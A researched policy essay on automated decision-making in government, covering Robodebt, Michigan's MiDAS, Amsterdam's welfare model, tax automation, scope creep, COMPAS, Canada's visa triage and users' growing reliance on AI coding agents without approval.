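The department had already done a better test. In 2014 it compared debts calculated by averaging with debts that staff had calculated manually, and just over 95% of them differed, according to a summary of the royal commission's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. That figure doesn't show how large the differences were, and some may have been trivial, but it was a strong reason to check their size before sending anyone a bill.

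### How the scheme survived its critics

Lawyers at a second department, Social Services, had advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 didn't mention averaging and said the way the government assessed income would not change. In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* found that one official, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled Social Services staff while they prepared the proposal. The commission also found that another official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017, and it cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

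By early 2017 newspapers had reported many cases of false debts, including families who received them at Christmas and a young man's suicide. In a report that April, the Ombudsman criticized the letters, the website and the lack of planning, and recommended a full evaluation before any further expansion. But the Ombudsman also concluded that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department. Ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

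Glenn had been somewhat reassured that about 20% of cases ended without a debt after the person responded, much as under the old procedure. The comparison was weak, because an officer used to look for the real figures even if the person gave none. Under Robodebt, the 20% included only people who had managed to show that they owed nothing, not those who had never seen the letter or couldn't find an old payslip.

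Some people appealed to a tribunal and won. Its members ruled repeatedly that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. The department applied each ruling only to the person who had appealed and kept averaging everyone else's income. Because the tribunal didn't publish these decisions, other recipients couldn't easily learn of them. The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged income in November 2019, two months after the Solicitor-General advised that it had no legal basis for doing so.

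The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totaling A$1.751 billion. It had planned to save A$4.7 billion. AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down* reports that the scheme saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million. Those 2023 figures exclude the further A$475 million in compensation that the Federal Court approved in June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

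The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government publish the rules behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them, and consider giving a body the power to audit such systems. Centrelink has since returned to using machine predictions, in a smaller role. Information Age's *Centrelink trials AI to detect fraud, prioritise debts* describes models that help assign staff to cases likely to end with no debt. The agency calls them "non-decision making."

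### Michigan's fraud findings

On October 1, 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began letting a rule-based system called MiDAS decide on its own whether people had committed fraud. It did so until August 7, 2015, for cases going back as far as 2007, according to Government Technology.

The state later re-examined 22,427 of the fraud findings, at first in cooperation with the US Department of Labor. It found no fraud in 20,965 of them, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). That error rate applies only to people MiDAS accused, not to its work on other claims. But it would have been easy to discover, because on average about nine in a random sample of ten findings would have been wrong.

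The agency then turned to about 28,000 cases that the computer had flagged but in which staff had played some part. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that by May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of these and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. Staff may have caught many of the computer's mistakes, though the two groups of cases may also have differed in other ways. Either way, nearly half of the reviewed accusations were wrong despite some staff involvement.

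In 72% of those reversals, the agency had averaged wages that employers reported by the quarter. A worker might earn $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lose the job and claim unemployment benefits for the other eight. Averaged over 13 weeks, the wages come to $500 a week, so the worker seems to have hidden a job while claiming benefits. This is the same mistake as in Australia, but the accusation is the more serious one of fraud, which requires intent that a mismatch between two numbers can't establish.

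Even an honest attempt to fill in the form could lead to a fraud finding. Northern Express describes a woman named Martin, whose part-time employer paid her every two weeks. She reported half of each paycheck as her weekly income. Her employer had reported what she actually earned each week, and because the numbers didn't match, MiDAS concluded that she had committed fraud. It took her a year and a half to clear her name, and she learned the details of the accusation only near the end.

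Since August 2015, Michigan has allowed only trained staff to make fraud findings. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the state reassigned the agency's director in January 2017. By August of that year, the state was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). A later director, Dale (2023), told the state's auditors in a letter that work on a $78 million replacement for the system had begun in 2022.

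### Amsterdam tests its model on real applicants

Amsterdam was more careful with Smart Check, a trained classifier that used 15 data points to select welfare applications for further investigation. By contrast, Rotterdam had never checked whether its fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

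The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register describes two comparisons between Smart Check and city staff. The first measured whether the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did, based on characteristics such as age, nationality and country of birth. The second measured how well it identified applications that deserved investigation. Before the pilot results were in, the city reported that Smart Check was better on almost all of the sensitive characteristics, and better than a staff member at choosing cases to investigate.

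Amsterdam revised its model after testing showed bias. When the city tried the new version on live applications, some biases remained, including one against women, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* reports that the model wrongly targeted migrants and men before the corrections, and Dutch nationals and women afterward. If so, the corrections, which gave some past cases more weight in training, moved the bias to other groups.

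The old data may have hidden this problem. A city usually has to investigate an application to learn whether it contained an error. If staff had investigated more migrants than other applicants, the records would contain more confirmed errors by migrants and fewer by everyone else, whatever the true rates were. Developers can adjust for known imbalances, but they can't know what investigations that never took place would have found. New applicants can also differ from past ones.

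According to the Pulitzer Center, the pilot showed that the system was still neither fair nor effective, and the city dropped it. Amsterdam released several versions of the model and data on how it had assessed real applicants, which let Lighthouse Reports and its partners examine what went wrong. The trial put people at less risk than Robodebt or MiDAS had because the model didn't determine who received welfare, though a false flag could still have put an honest applicant through an investigation.

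### Nevada starts with appeals

Nevada plans to use a language model on appeals of unemployment benefit decisions. Specialists called referees hear these appeals. In 2024 the state had more than 10,000 outstanding appeals, about 1,500 of them left over from the pandemic, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*.

The tool runs on Google's software. It retrieves relevant passages from state law and past appeals, analyzes the hearing transcript and the evidence, and drafts a decision in about five minutes, according to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*. A person must verify the result. The state signed the contract in August 2024 and has been testing the system since that summer. Hoodline's *Nevada Lets Google's Robot Judge Tackle Jobless Appeals Backlog* (2026) reports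 that the contract requires a 90% success rate in reviewers' assessments.

The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that disappointing accuracy delayed the launch of the state's AI tool for unemployment appeals. In March 2026, the state had spent about $1.1 million of the tool's $2.6 million price and expected to start using it within weeks.

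Testing on appeals is better evidence for this use than a record on simple claims, because the test cases are the same kind as the live ones. A 90% pass mark is also clearer than anything the courts in Los Angeles or Riverside have announced. But it would allow 1,000 failed drafts in 10,000 appeals, and many of those could be in a small group of unusual cases.

The referee would have to catch the bad drafts. A draft that misstates the transcript should be easier to catch than one based on a transcript that lacks a fact the law requires. The models in Afane and colleagues' test often missed such gaps. A fluent draft could make it harder to notice that nobody asked the necessary question at the hearing.

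### What the agencies knew and why they went ahead

The agencies gave similar reasons for automating. Scott Britton, a former manager in Australia's Department of Human Services, told the royal commission that the idea for Robodebt came from "overwhelming" workloads and pressure to find savings. Michigan officials said that MiDAS was saving money, streamlining claims and rooting out fraud, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015).

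Nevada was short of experts. Carl Stanfield, the employment department's chief information officer, told Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025) that extra staff wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because appeals require people who know the law. The state also hoped for more consistent decisions, according to a project description from NASCIO (2025), an association of state technology officials. Amsterdam expected to treat people more fairly and choose its investigations better.

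Australia's department knew the most about its method's faults before it removed the human check. It had the 2014 comparison and the legal warning, and its own guidelines described the danger of averaging. It also knew that the system that produced the notices had technical problems. But the government had already counted on the savings, and most of them depended on keeping staff out of the process. "It wasn't really an option at the time to not deliver," Britton said.

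Michigan had at least one warning while MiDAS was running. A September 2014 report by the firm CSG found that tasks from older cases made up a third of the agency's workload and were more complicated, partly because the data came from an earlier system. MiDAS kept deciding fraud cases alone for another 11 months.

Amsterdam began its pilot with more encouraging results than either of them, since its tests suggested that the model was fairer than its staff. It still said in advance that it would use the pilot to decide whether the new method was better for residents.

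## Which tax returns may a machine settle alone?

In Australia and Michigan, the agencies themselves took people out of the process. In Germany, Finland and the United States, the law limits what a tax agency may settle by computer alone. Germany allows automatic settlement of any return that gives no reason for an official to step in. Finland requires the agency to work out in advance which cases need no individual judgment. The United States lists the errors its tax agency may correct without the usual procedure, and Congress has extended that list from arithmetic mistakes to questions about who qualifies for a credit.

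### Germany: automatic unless there is a reason to look

German tax offices had strong reasons to automate early. Kube (2021), in *Steuer 4.0*, notes that they handle returns in bulk, often with less than 20 minutes to check an employee's, and that tax law suits algorithms because it deals with numbers. A 2016 reform allowed them to process returns without an official. Under the rule, reproduced in Haufe's *Abgabenordnung § 155 Steuerfestsetzung*, they may set, correct or cancel an assessment entirely by computer, using the taxpayer's statements and the information they already hold, as long as there is no reason for an official to handle the case. The system can therefore decide against the taxpayer, which Canada's visa tool cannot do to an applicant.

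A return goes through these steps:

1. The taxpayer files it and can use a free-text field to explain anything that an official should see. An entry of this kind is a legal reason for human handling.
2. A risk filter checks the return and flags points that need attention. Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), a report by a state audit office, gives two examples: something the taxpayer has never declared before, and figures that differ sharply from last year's.
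3. An official deals with the flagged points and, as a rule, nothing else on the return.
4. Officials also receive a random selection of returns for full review, in which they must look beyond the flags.
5. The computer can settle the rest.

The random selection is meant to find mistakes that the filter misses. Suppose a teacher wrongly deducts the cost of the same home office every year. Nothing on the return is new and no figure has changed, so a filter that relied on the two signs above would pass it. Even if another line were flagged, an official who checked only flagged lines would miss the mistake. A full review could find it, and if the same mistake turned up in several returns, the office could add a check for it to the filter.

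The law requires a "sufficient" number of random reviews but gives no percentage. It also sets no error rate above which a tax office must stop settling a type of return automatically. An office could therefore meet the requirement, find many mistakes and still keep settling those returns automatically.

The free-text field lets taxpayers trigger escalation before the decision. This is useful to taxpayers who know their case is unusual, perhaps because they disagree with the tax office about what the law means. It does much less for people who don't know, such as the homeowner who didn't realize that a builder's license mattered and would have left the field blank.

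Taxpayers can't look up all of what the filter checks, because the law keeps details secret if publishing them could endanger fair and lawful taxation. For example, someone who knew that the filter ignored expenses below €500 could claim €499. When parliament considered the reform, the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, accepted that some secrecy might be necessary but wanted as little as possible. It also said that a filter could prevent arbitrary decisions by applying the same criteria to every return. That is an advantage over officials who have 20 minutes for each return, but outsiders can't easily check whether secret criteria are good.

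Human officials never checked everything. In a statement for the same parliamentary process, Brandt explained that, under court decisions going back to the 1950s, tax offices don't have to investigate further unless the facts raise doubts. The machine should therefore be compared with a quick human check, which probably missed the teacher's home office too. But an official who read the whole return might have had a doubt that the programmers hadn't anticipated.

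### Finland: no individual judgment

Germany's general administrative law is stricter than its tax law, permitting a fully automatic decision only if a law allows it and the agency has no discretion. Finland has taken a similar approach for its public authorities, including the tax administration.

The Finnish tax administration had already automated a great many decisions by 2019, when a deputy parliamentary ombudsman found that the practice had no adequate basis in law. The same year, parliament's Constitutional Law Committee called for general legislation on automated decisions. A particular concern was who would be responsible for a decision that no official had made, since Finland's constitution makes officials answerable for the lawfulness of what they do.

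The reform took effect in May 2023. An authority may now decide a case automatically only if the case contains nothing that the authority has determined in advance requires case-by-case judgment. If a case does contain such an element, an official can assess that part and leave the rest to the computer. The computer must follow processing rules that people have written based on the law. A person must generally be able to ask for a free review of an automatic decision, unless it gave them what they wanted.

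An office therefore has to break a category into the facts that decide a case before opening it to automation. Suppose it wants to automate a deduction for travel to work. Multiplying a distance by a fixed rate takes no judgment. But if the law also lets some people deduct the cost of driving because public transport would be unreasonable for them, someone has to decide what "unreasonable" means for a nurse whose shift ends at 2 a.m. The office could automate the ordinary claims and send the others to staff. It must record its decision to use the system before it starts and monitor quality afterward.

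The Finnish test is a good way to find hard cases early, because it requires somebody to think about what a category contains instead of its label. But it depends on the office recognizing where judgment is needed, and an office can remove the judgment from a decision by choosing a cruder rule. Australia's Robodebt scheme produced false debts by dividing a year's income by 26, which takes no judgment. The Finnish test would have stopped it only if an official had noticed that the hard part was deciding whether the average was fair to use.

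The requirement for human-written rules also excludes most newer AI. A trained classifier or a language model could help an official, but it can't make the final decision, however accurate it is. The German wording requires only that the process be automated, so it doesn't rule out a filter that has learned from old returns. The random reviews matter more with such a filter, because nobody could read a list of what it checks.

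### How the American list grew

When the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) thinks somebody owes more tax, it must normally send a notice of deficiency. The taxpayer then has 90 days to go to the Tax Court without paying first. Under its "math error" power, the IRS can skip this step. It changes the return by fixed rules, sends a notice and can collect the money unless the taxpayer objects within 60 days.

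Before 1976 the power covered only "mathematical errors." The amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code* show how Congress extended it:

| Year | Main additions |
|---|---|
| 1976 | Clerical errors, including misused tax tables, inconsistent entries, missing information and amounts above a fixed limit |
| 1996 | Missing identification numbers for dependents and for the earned income credit, which supports low-paid workers |
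| 1998 | Children whose age doesn't match their number; any number that doesn't match the issuing agency's records now counts as missing |
| 2001 | Earned income credit claims for a child when a federal registry lists the taxpayer as the noncustodial parent |
| 2015 | Claims for certain credits by people the IRS has banned from them |
| 2022 | Missing product and vehicle numbers for clean energy credits |

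Congress has also removed categories, mostly for temporary credits that had ended. There were 22 categories in 2022, and a copy of the statute, the U.S. Code's *Restrictions applicable to deficiencies; petition to Tax Court*, shows 27 by November 2025. The newest categories cover missing Social Security numbers for items such as the deductions for tips, overtime and older people.

The IRS can find an arithmetic error from the return alone. From the late 1990s it could also treat a conflict with another agency's records as an error, but those records may not show whether a claim is legally valid. The earned income credit for a child, for example, depends largely on where the child lived. A registry of child support orders shows what a court decided, so it won't show that a teenager moved in with the other parent in February. Most claims that conflict with the registry are probably wrong, but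 that parent's valid claim would look the same as the others.

The 2015 addition can let the IRS treat a judgment about intent as a clerical matter. The law bans people from the earned income credit for two years if they claimed it with reckless or intentional disregard of the rules. Neither an honest mistake nor negligence is enough. But the National Taxpayer Advocate, who heads an independent office within the IRS that represents taxpayers, reports in the *2026 Purple Book* (2026) that IRS procedures allow automatic two-year bans in some cases and that the agency has extended the practice to part of the child tax credit. If someone under a ban claims the credit again, the IRS can reject the claim as a math error, even if they now qualify.

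The Advocate argues that a computer can't assess a person's state of mind and that no ban should be automatic. Michigan's false fraud findings are a good reason to agree. The credit lost is also large, averaging 26% of income among eligible taxpayers who received a two-year ban notice in 2024. Requiring a manager's signature wouldn't solve the problem unless the IRS enforced it, since three studies by the Advocate's office found that approval was often missing where the rules already required it.

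### What happened to the dependents

The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Math Errors Committed on Individual Tax Returns* (2011) reviewed seemingly clerical corrections the IRS made for tax year 2009, when a dependent's number was missing or incorrect. If a child's number didn't match official records, the IRS removed the child from the return along with any credits that depended on the child. It later reversed at least part of the correction on 55% of the returns with incorrect numbers. About 150,000 taxpayers got money back, nearly $2,000 each on average. The average delay was 12 weeks, though half of them waited four weeks or less.

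The computer was usually right that the number was wrong, but it was a mistake to treat a wrong number as if there were no child. A parent might have swapped two digits in a real child's number, and the IRS often had the correct one in its own files. The researchers examined a random sample of 402 reversed cases and concluded that the agency could have resolved 56% of them from information it already held.

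IRS staff searched internal records when the taxpayer's own number was wrong, but for a dependent's number they had instructions to search only the return and its attachments. Electronic filing was another solution, because the system generally rejected a return with a wrong number until the taxpayer fixed it. More than 95% of the returns with these errors were on paper.

The reversal rate is an imperfect measure of how often the IRS was wrong. It may overstate errors, since the law requires the IRS to cancel a math error assessment if the taxpayer objects in time, even without evidence. The agency can then start again with the usual procedure. The rate also leaves out people who never objected, so the researchers drew another sample of 105 cases in which the taxpayer had received no refund. By the time they checked, the IRS had adjusted 38% of these accounts. In about half of the others,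 its own records would have supported at least one of the dependents. The study estimates that more than 40,000 taxpayers lost at least $44 million this way, but that estimate rests on about 34 cases, so the true figures could be much higher or lower.

The IRS could not produce a better figure. In a reply published by the Taxpayer Advocate Service, it said it couldn't be certain that a given reversal was related to a particular math error. Unless the IRS can link reversals to the corrections that caused them, it can't tell which of its categories work.

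Taxpayers who disputed a correction didn't always get the right result. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the Treasury's inspector general for tax examined 260 disputed corrections from the first seven months of 2010. The IRS had resolved 40% of them late and 17% wrongly.

### Clearer notices

An American taxpayer can cancel an assessment by objecting within 60 days, whereas a note in the German free-text field only brings in an official. The American trigger for escalation is stronger in that respect, but it comes after the decision, and people can't use it well if they don't understand the notice. Some notices listed several possible errors without identifying the one that applied, and some didn't mention the 60-day deadline, according to the National Taxpayer Advocate's *A Win for Taxpayers* (2025).

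Congress changed this in late 2025. Under the new law, a notice must identify the line on the return, explain the reason for the change and give the exact date by which the taxpayer must object. For example, a notice that once reported only an error in a pandemic rebate would have to explain that the taxpayer had already received the full amount. The law's effective date is December 1, 2026, a year after the president signed it, according to Greenberg Traurig's *IRS Math and Taxpayer Help Act Aims to Modernize IRS Error Notices* (2025).

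The law also requires a trial of certified or registered mail and a report to Congress on errors and reversals (Johnson & Wales University, *Passage of the IRS Math and Taxpayer Help Act*, 2025). If the report separates the categories, Congress can see which corrections the IRS most often reverses.

Clearer notices should help people who open them and have time to reply, but they don't make the corrections more accurate. In 2011, the Advocate's office recommended that the IRS search its own records before it removes a child from a return. The National Taxpayer Advocate still recommends this, but the 2025 law doesn't require it.

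### A gate in law or a gate in numbers

A list in a statute is predictable because taxpayers and their advisers can read it and the IRS can't add a category by itself. The Treasury has asked several times for the power to add categories. It wanted to correct returns whenever they conflicted with government databases, or with private databases it would name in regulations. The Advocate objects that the Treasury would then judge whether its own data was reliable.

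But lawmakers can misjudge how hard a category is. Congress classified missing identification numbers for dependents as a clerical error in 1996. The Advocate's study came 15 years later, and the category is still on the list. A statute also doesn't settle everything about how an agency uses its power. In a 2018 blog post republished by Taxconnections, the Advocate complained that the IRS had expanded its use of the math error power without new legislation or public comment.

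A limit on measured error could have caught the problem with dependents much sooner. Suppose the IRS had to suspend automatic corrections in any category where it later reversed more than 10% of them. With 55% reversed, corrections involving dependents would probably have been suspended in their first year, and they could have resumed once staff began to search internal records. Corrections of arithmetic errors would presumably have stayed under the limit throughout.

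The limit is weak because whoever runs the system usually counts the reversals. The agency could raise the limit to 20%, or stop counting reversals that it blamed on the taxpayer's typing. The veterans' agency did something similar when it counted a faulty summary as accurate unless the software's logic was at fault. An office can change a definition in an internal memo, without the public vote needed to change a statute. Reversals can also fall because fewer people object, so an agency might stay below the limit more easily if it made its notices harder to understand.

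The two approaches can work together. Germany's law requires the random reviews that would measure error, and could be improved by publishing the result and setting a limit. The Advocate would leave the list to Congress and bar the IRS from using any new data or criteria for automatic corrections until the Treasury had published an evaluation of their reliability for that purpose. For clerical errors, the IRS would also have to search its own files first, and could not use the power if it had to evaluate documents to decide. This last condition would stop a language model from rejecting a parent's custody papers under this power, even if the model read them well.

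The evaluation would have to cover the whole correction, though, not only the data. In 2009 the government's records of children's numbers may have been almost perfect, and a test of those records would have supported the category. But it would not have shown how often a wrong number meant that the taxpayer had no right to claim the child, which the IRS needed to know.

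## How does an AI's scope widen without a decision to widen it?

Congress has to vote before the IRS can add to its list of automatic corrections, so every addition leaves a public record. Most institutions can expand an AI's role much less formally. This allows scope creep, in which the role grows without a required approval step. Someone lowers a setting or finds a second use for a score, and a year later the system is doing a job that nobody approved.

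Legal scholars write about a closely related problem, function creep. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore disputable change in what a data-processing system properly does. The system ends up doing something different in kind, but people don't notice because each step looks like a little more of the same. People also use the term as an accusation, to call for debate about a change that others have treated as ordinary growth.

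An essay from the AI Now Institute objects that this definition treats creep as an exception. It argues that the ability to take on new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems, so creep is how they normally develop. If so, an institution should decide in advance which changes need approval rather than wait for signs of creep.

### Small changes that widen a remit

An AI's scope widens most obviously when people start using it for a new purpose. Suppose a city predicts which tenants will fall behind on rent so that it can offer them advice. Its housing office then starts using the same predictions to choose between applicants for apartments. The software is the same, but a false alarm that used to lead to an unnecessary phone call now keeps an applicant from getting a home. Nobody has tested the predictions on applicants.

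Lowering an AI's confidence threshold can let in harder cases while its overall accuracy still looks fine. Suppose a visa office lets a tool approve 30,000 simple applications a year, provided that officers would have approved at least 99% of them. The office estimates from checks that officers would have refused only 120, or 0.4%. Since that is well within the limit, the office lowers the confidence threshold, and the tool approves another 20,000 applications, of which officers would have refused 380, or 1.9%. The total is 500 in 50,000, or 1%, so the tool still meets the standard. But officers would have refused the added applications at nearly five times the rate of the original ones.

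The share of an AI's decisions that people review can fall without anyone choosing to reduce it. Staff who check 100 of the 1,000 decisions a system makes each day review 10% of them. If the system's workload grows to 5,000 decisions and staff still have time to check only 100, they review 2%. If 5% of the decisions now come from a new category, the daily sample will contain only about five from that category.

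A new label for the cases an AI handles can also widen its scope. In February 2022, Canada's immigration department (IRCC) prepared a parliamentary briefing that described its visitor visa tool as identifying "routine" applications. In a briefing a month later, IRCC called them "non-complex". Nothing suggests that the tool had changed, but a rare type of application can be simple, so "non-complex" could cover cases that "routine" would have excluded. Congress made a more consequential choice of label when it classed missing identification numbers as clerical errors.

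A tool's label can affect whether it gets assessed at all. Chinook, a spreadsheet-based program that IRCC introduced in 2018, gathers information from many applications so that officers can process them faster. IRCC maintains that Chinook uses no AI and makes no decisions. Its list of tools classes the program as a "processing aid" and shows the impact assessment as still in progress. But an aid can influence decisions through the information it shows. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports complaints from immigration lawyers that officers sometimes relied on the condensed information instead of the full application.

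A backlog creates pressure to skip the readiness check, as it did before Robodebt. Delay harms people, so a long queue is a good reason to want to expand the system's use, but it doesn't show that the system is ready. Expansion may not shorten the wait by much, since speeding up one step does little for applicants who then wait for the next. A 2023 audit of Canadian spousal applications, reported in *Fair Process* (Tao, 2025), seems to show only a minor difference in processing time between applications with automated eligibility checks and those officers assessed by hand.

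Finally, an AI that is only meant to give advice can end up making the decisions in practice, even though people still formally make them. Suppose clerks have 20 minutes to review each recommendation from an AI, and they accept 95% of them. Their manager concludes that five minutes is enough. The clerks now have less time to find reasons to disagree, so they accept 98%, and the manager takes this as a sign that the AI has improved.

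### COMPAS at sentencing

COMPAS is software that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Such a score is clearly useful for deciding how closely to supervise someone. By 2016, courts were increasingly using the scores during sentencing, according to *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016), a ProPublica article in Urban Milwaukee.

The case that tested this use began with a drive-by shooting in La Crosse, Wisconsin. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis drove the car. He denied any part in the shooting, but he admitted trying to flee an officer and did not contest a charge of taking the car without its owner's consent. The judge considered his COMPAS scores, among other factors, and sentenced him to six years.

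His appeal led to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The justices unanimously held that a judge may consider a COMPAS score without violating a defendant's right to due process, provided the judge observes certain limits. ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances* lists the uses the court allowed and barred:

| Allowed, as one factor among others | Not allowed |
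|---|---|
| Finding people bound for prison who could be diverted to an alternative | Deciding whether somebody goes to prison |
| Judging whether somebody can be supervised safely in the community | Deciding how long or severe the sentence is |
| Setting the terms of probation and supervision | |

The court also required written warnings about the tool's limitations. MPR News' *Wisconsin Supreme Court allows offender risk test that considers gender* (2016) reports that judges should explain that the score is only one of many factors.

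The distinction between allowed and barred uses makes sense in principle, because a forecast of reoffending has some bearing on supervision but doesn't measure how serious the crime was. In practice, the two kinds of use are very close. A judge who decides that somebody can't be supervised safely in the community has nearly chosen prison, and the same judge reads the same score for both questions.

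It is also hard to tell whether a judge has kept to the limits. According to *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, a page by equivant, the company that sells COMPAS, the court accepted the score in Loomis's case because the sentencing judge had explained that other, independent factors supported its use. That explanation shows that the judge had other reasons, but not whether the sentence would have been the same if the judge had never seen the score. Researchers could test this by giving judges identical files with and without a score.

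The opinion also suggests why risk scores appeal to sentencing courts. The Wisconsin Supreme Court began its opinion with a 2007 resolution in which state chief justices supported sentencing practices that reduce reoffending. Once courts adopt that goal, a forecast of reoffending can seem relevant to almost any sentencing decision, so the software's role can grow even if nobody changes the software.

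### Canada's visitor visa tool

IRCC announced the steps by which it expanded Canada's visitor visa tool and published assessments of most of them, but the tool's scope sometimes grew faster than the evidence for using it.

Nalbandian (2021), in *Using Machine-Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications*, gives four reasons why IRCC started with visitor visas. The applications were not particularly complex, the stakes were relatively low, the department needed help with the volume, and it had plenty of structured data. More than half of visitor visa applications in 2018 came from China and India.

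The tool first used rules written by officers to remove applications with possible problems, such as a security concern or a missing consent letter for a child. A trained model then sorted the rest into three tiers. It approved the eligibility of Tier 1, the simplest applications, and officers assessed the other two tiers.

Every day, officers also assessed 10% of the Tier 1 applications from scratch, without knowing that the model had approved them. Up to February 2020, the officers and the model agreed 99% of the time. This is a strong check because the officers couldn't defer to the model without knowing its answer.

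Outside that sample, IRCC told officers not to revisit the eligibility of a Tier 1 application unless they came across information that affected it. An officer still made the final decision on every visa, but the model's approval normally settled eligibility. Nalbandian warns that the instruction may encourage officers to accept the model's approvals without being certain they are correct.

The sorting may also bias officers against an applicant. IRCC doesn't tell them how the tool has sorted a file, but Tao points out that they can infer it from the work they are given. Apart from the blind sample, every file they get for an eligibility check comes from one of the harder tiers, which an officer might take as a hint that something is wrong. IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026) describes training meant to prevent this, in which officers learn that a file the tool hasn't approved doesn't necessarily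 deserve a refusal.

By 2020, IRCC had added a system for applications submitted through visa centers in India. The table shows the original 2018 tool and the main expansions from 2021 on, with dates from IRCC and Tao.

| Tool introduced | Applications | Impact assessment published |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Online visitor visas, China and India | January 21, 2022 |
| Spring 2021 | Spouses and partners in Canada | August 5, 2021 |
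| January 2022 | Visitor visas, all other countries | January 21, 2022 |
| October 2022 | Visitors already in Canada | October 7, 2022 |
| Late 2023 | Work permits for International Experience Canada, a travel and work program | November 7, 2023 |
| May 2024 | Spouses and partners abroad | May 30, 2024 |

The 2018 tool predates the federal directive that requires these assessments, but the spousal tool came after it. IRCC dates the spousal tool's launch to spring 2021 but didn't complete the assessment until that summer. "Launch" may refer to the start of the project, but if it means use on real applications, the assessment came too late to be a condition for that use.

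IRCC had considered visitor visas a suitable place to start partly because a refusal was less serious than in permanent residence cases. That reason did not apply to spousal applications for permanent residence, on which IRCC was using similar methods three years later.

When IRCC extended the visitor visa tool to the rest of the world, it published the new assessment three days before the announcement. But the peer review that now accompanies the assessment dates from 2018, and IRCC made it public only in January 2025. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) acknowledges that the review doesn't cover everything in the later directive. The review also couldn't have tested a model that IRCC introduced in 2022.

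The reviewers, from Canada's National Research Council, called the method "excellent, simple and clear." They mostly examined how IRCC built its models, not how officers used the results. They also suggested trying more complex models, but IRCC kept its decision trees because people can follow how the trees reach an answer. Nalbandian would have preferred an outside reviewer with no interest in the project's success, since the council is itself a government body.

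Visitor visas from all other countries were probably a harder category for the tool. China and India had separate models, each built from a large number of similar applications. A single third model covered every other country, many of which send few applications. If that model worked badly for a country with few applications, the overall agreement rate would hardly change. IRCC may have tested for this, since its assessment lists bias tests and data checks, but Das and colleagues note that many of the documents aren't public.

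The impact assessment did not distinguish much between the steps. It has 65 questions about risk, only nine of which need a long written answer, and converts the answers into a level from 1 to 4. According to Tao, IRCC rated all its assessed projects as medium impact, whether they dealt with tourists or spouses. The department fills out the questionnaire for its own system, and there is no public comment period.

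Later approval checks improved in some ways. For the International Experience Canada tool, IRCC published a peer review and an analysis of effects on different groups. The reviewers asked for a clearer monitoring plan. In response, IRCC planned to have staff fully assess a random sample of applications twice a week, partly to stop officers from relying too much on the tool (*Peer review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*). The program has kept growing. In November 2025, the Open Government Portal published an assessment for a tool that checks eligibility for study permit extensions.

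### Giving agents more freedom

Individual users can also widen an AI's authority. Anthropic studied this in Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software and by default asks for approval of each action. New users let it work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the study, reports that the share was above 40% after roughly 750 sessions.

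This may reflect learned trust. Someone who has watched an agent complete hundreds of tasks knows more about its strengths than a beginner. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, and the rate rose from 5% to about 9% with experience. They may have stopped checking every step and started watching for signs of trouble, which could be a better use of their attention.

The same figures could reflect less care by users. Approving every action is tedious, and people may turn approvals off for that reason. Experienced users may interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks, on which it makes more mistakes, so more interruptions don't prove that users catch a larger share of its mistakes. An interruption may also come too late to prevent an action that a manual approval would have stopped.

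Other explanations involve no change in trust. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's text, notes that some users may be adjusting the default settings to suit them. People who found the agent unreliable may also have given up long before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group behind. To separate trust from carelessness, researchers would need to know how many of the agent's errors users catch at each stage, which they could perhaps measure by planting errors.

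Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than users give them. It cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. A programmer who can test and undo the agent's work might accept that failure rate, but a benefits office could not, because a family might miss a rent payment before anyone noticed the mistake.

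Individual choices to reduce review are dangerous for an institution because they add up. If 100 caseworkers each turn off manual approval when they feel ready, the office moves from full review to almost none, even though its written policy may still require a person to check everything.

### Why it is hard to go back

An institution can switch an AI off in a minute, but it may no longer have the staff to do the work. Suppose an office receives 1,000 cases a day. The 600 routine cases take 10 minutes each, and the other 400 take an hour each. An AI that takes over the routine cases handles 60% of the cases but saves only 100 of the 500 hours of work, or 20%. If the office cuts its staff by 20%, it will later need 25% more people than it has left to take those cases back.

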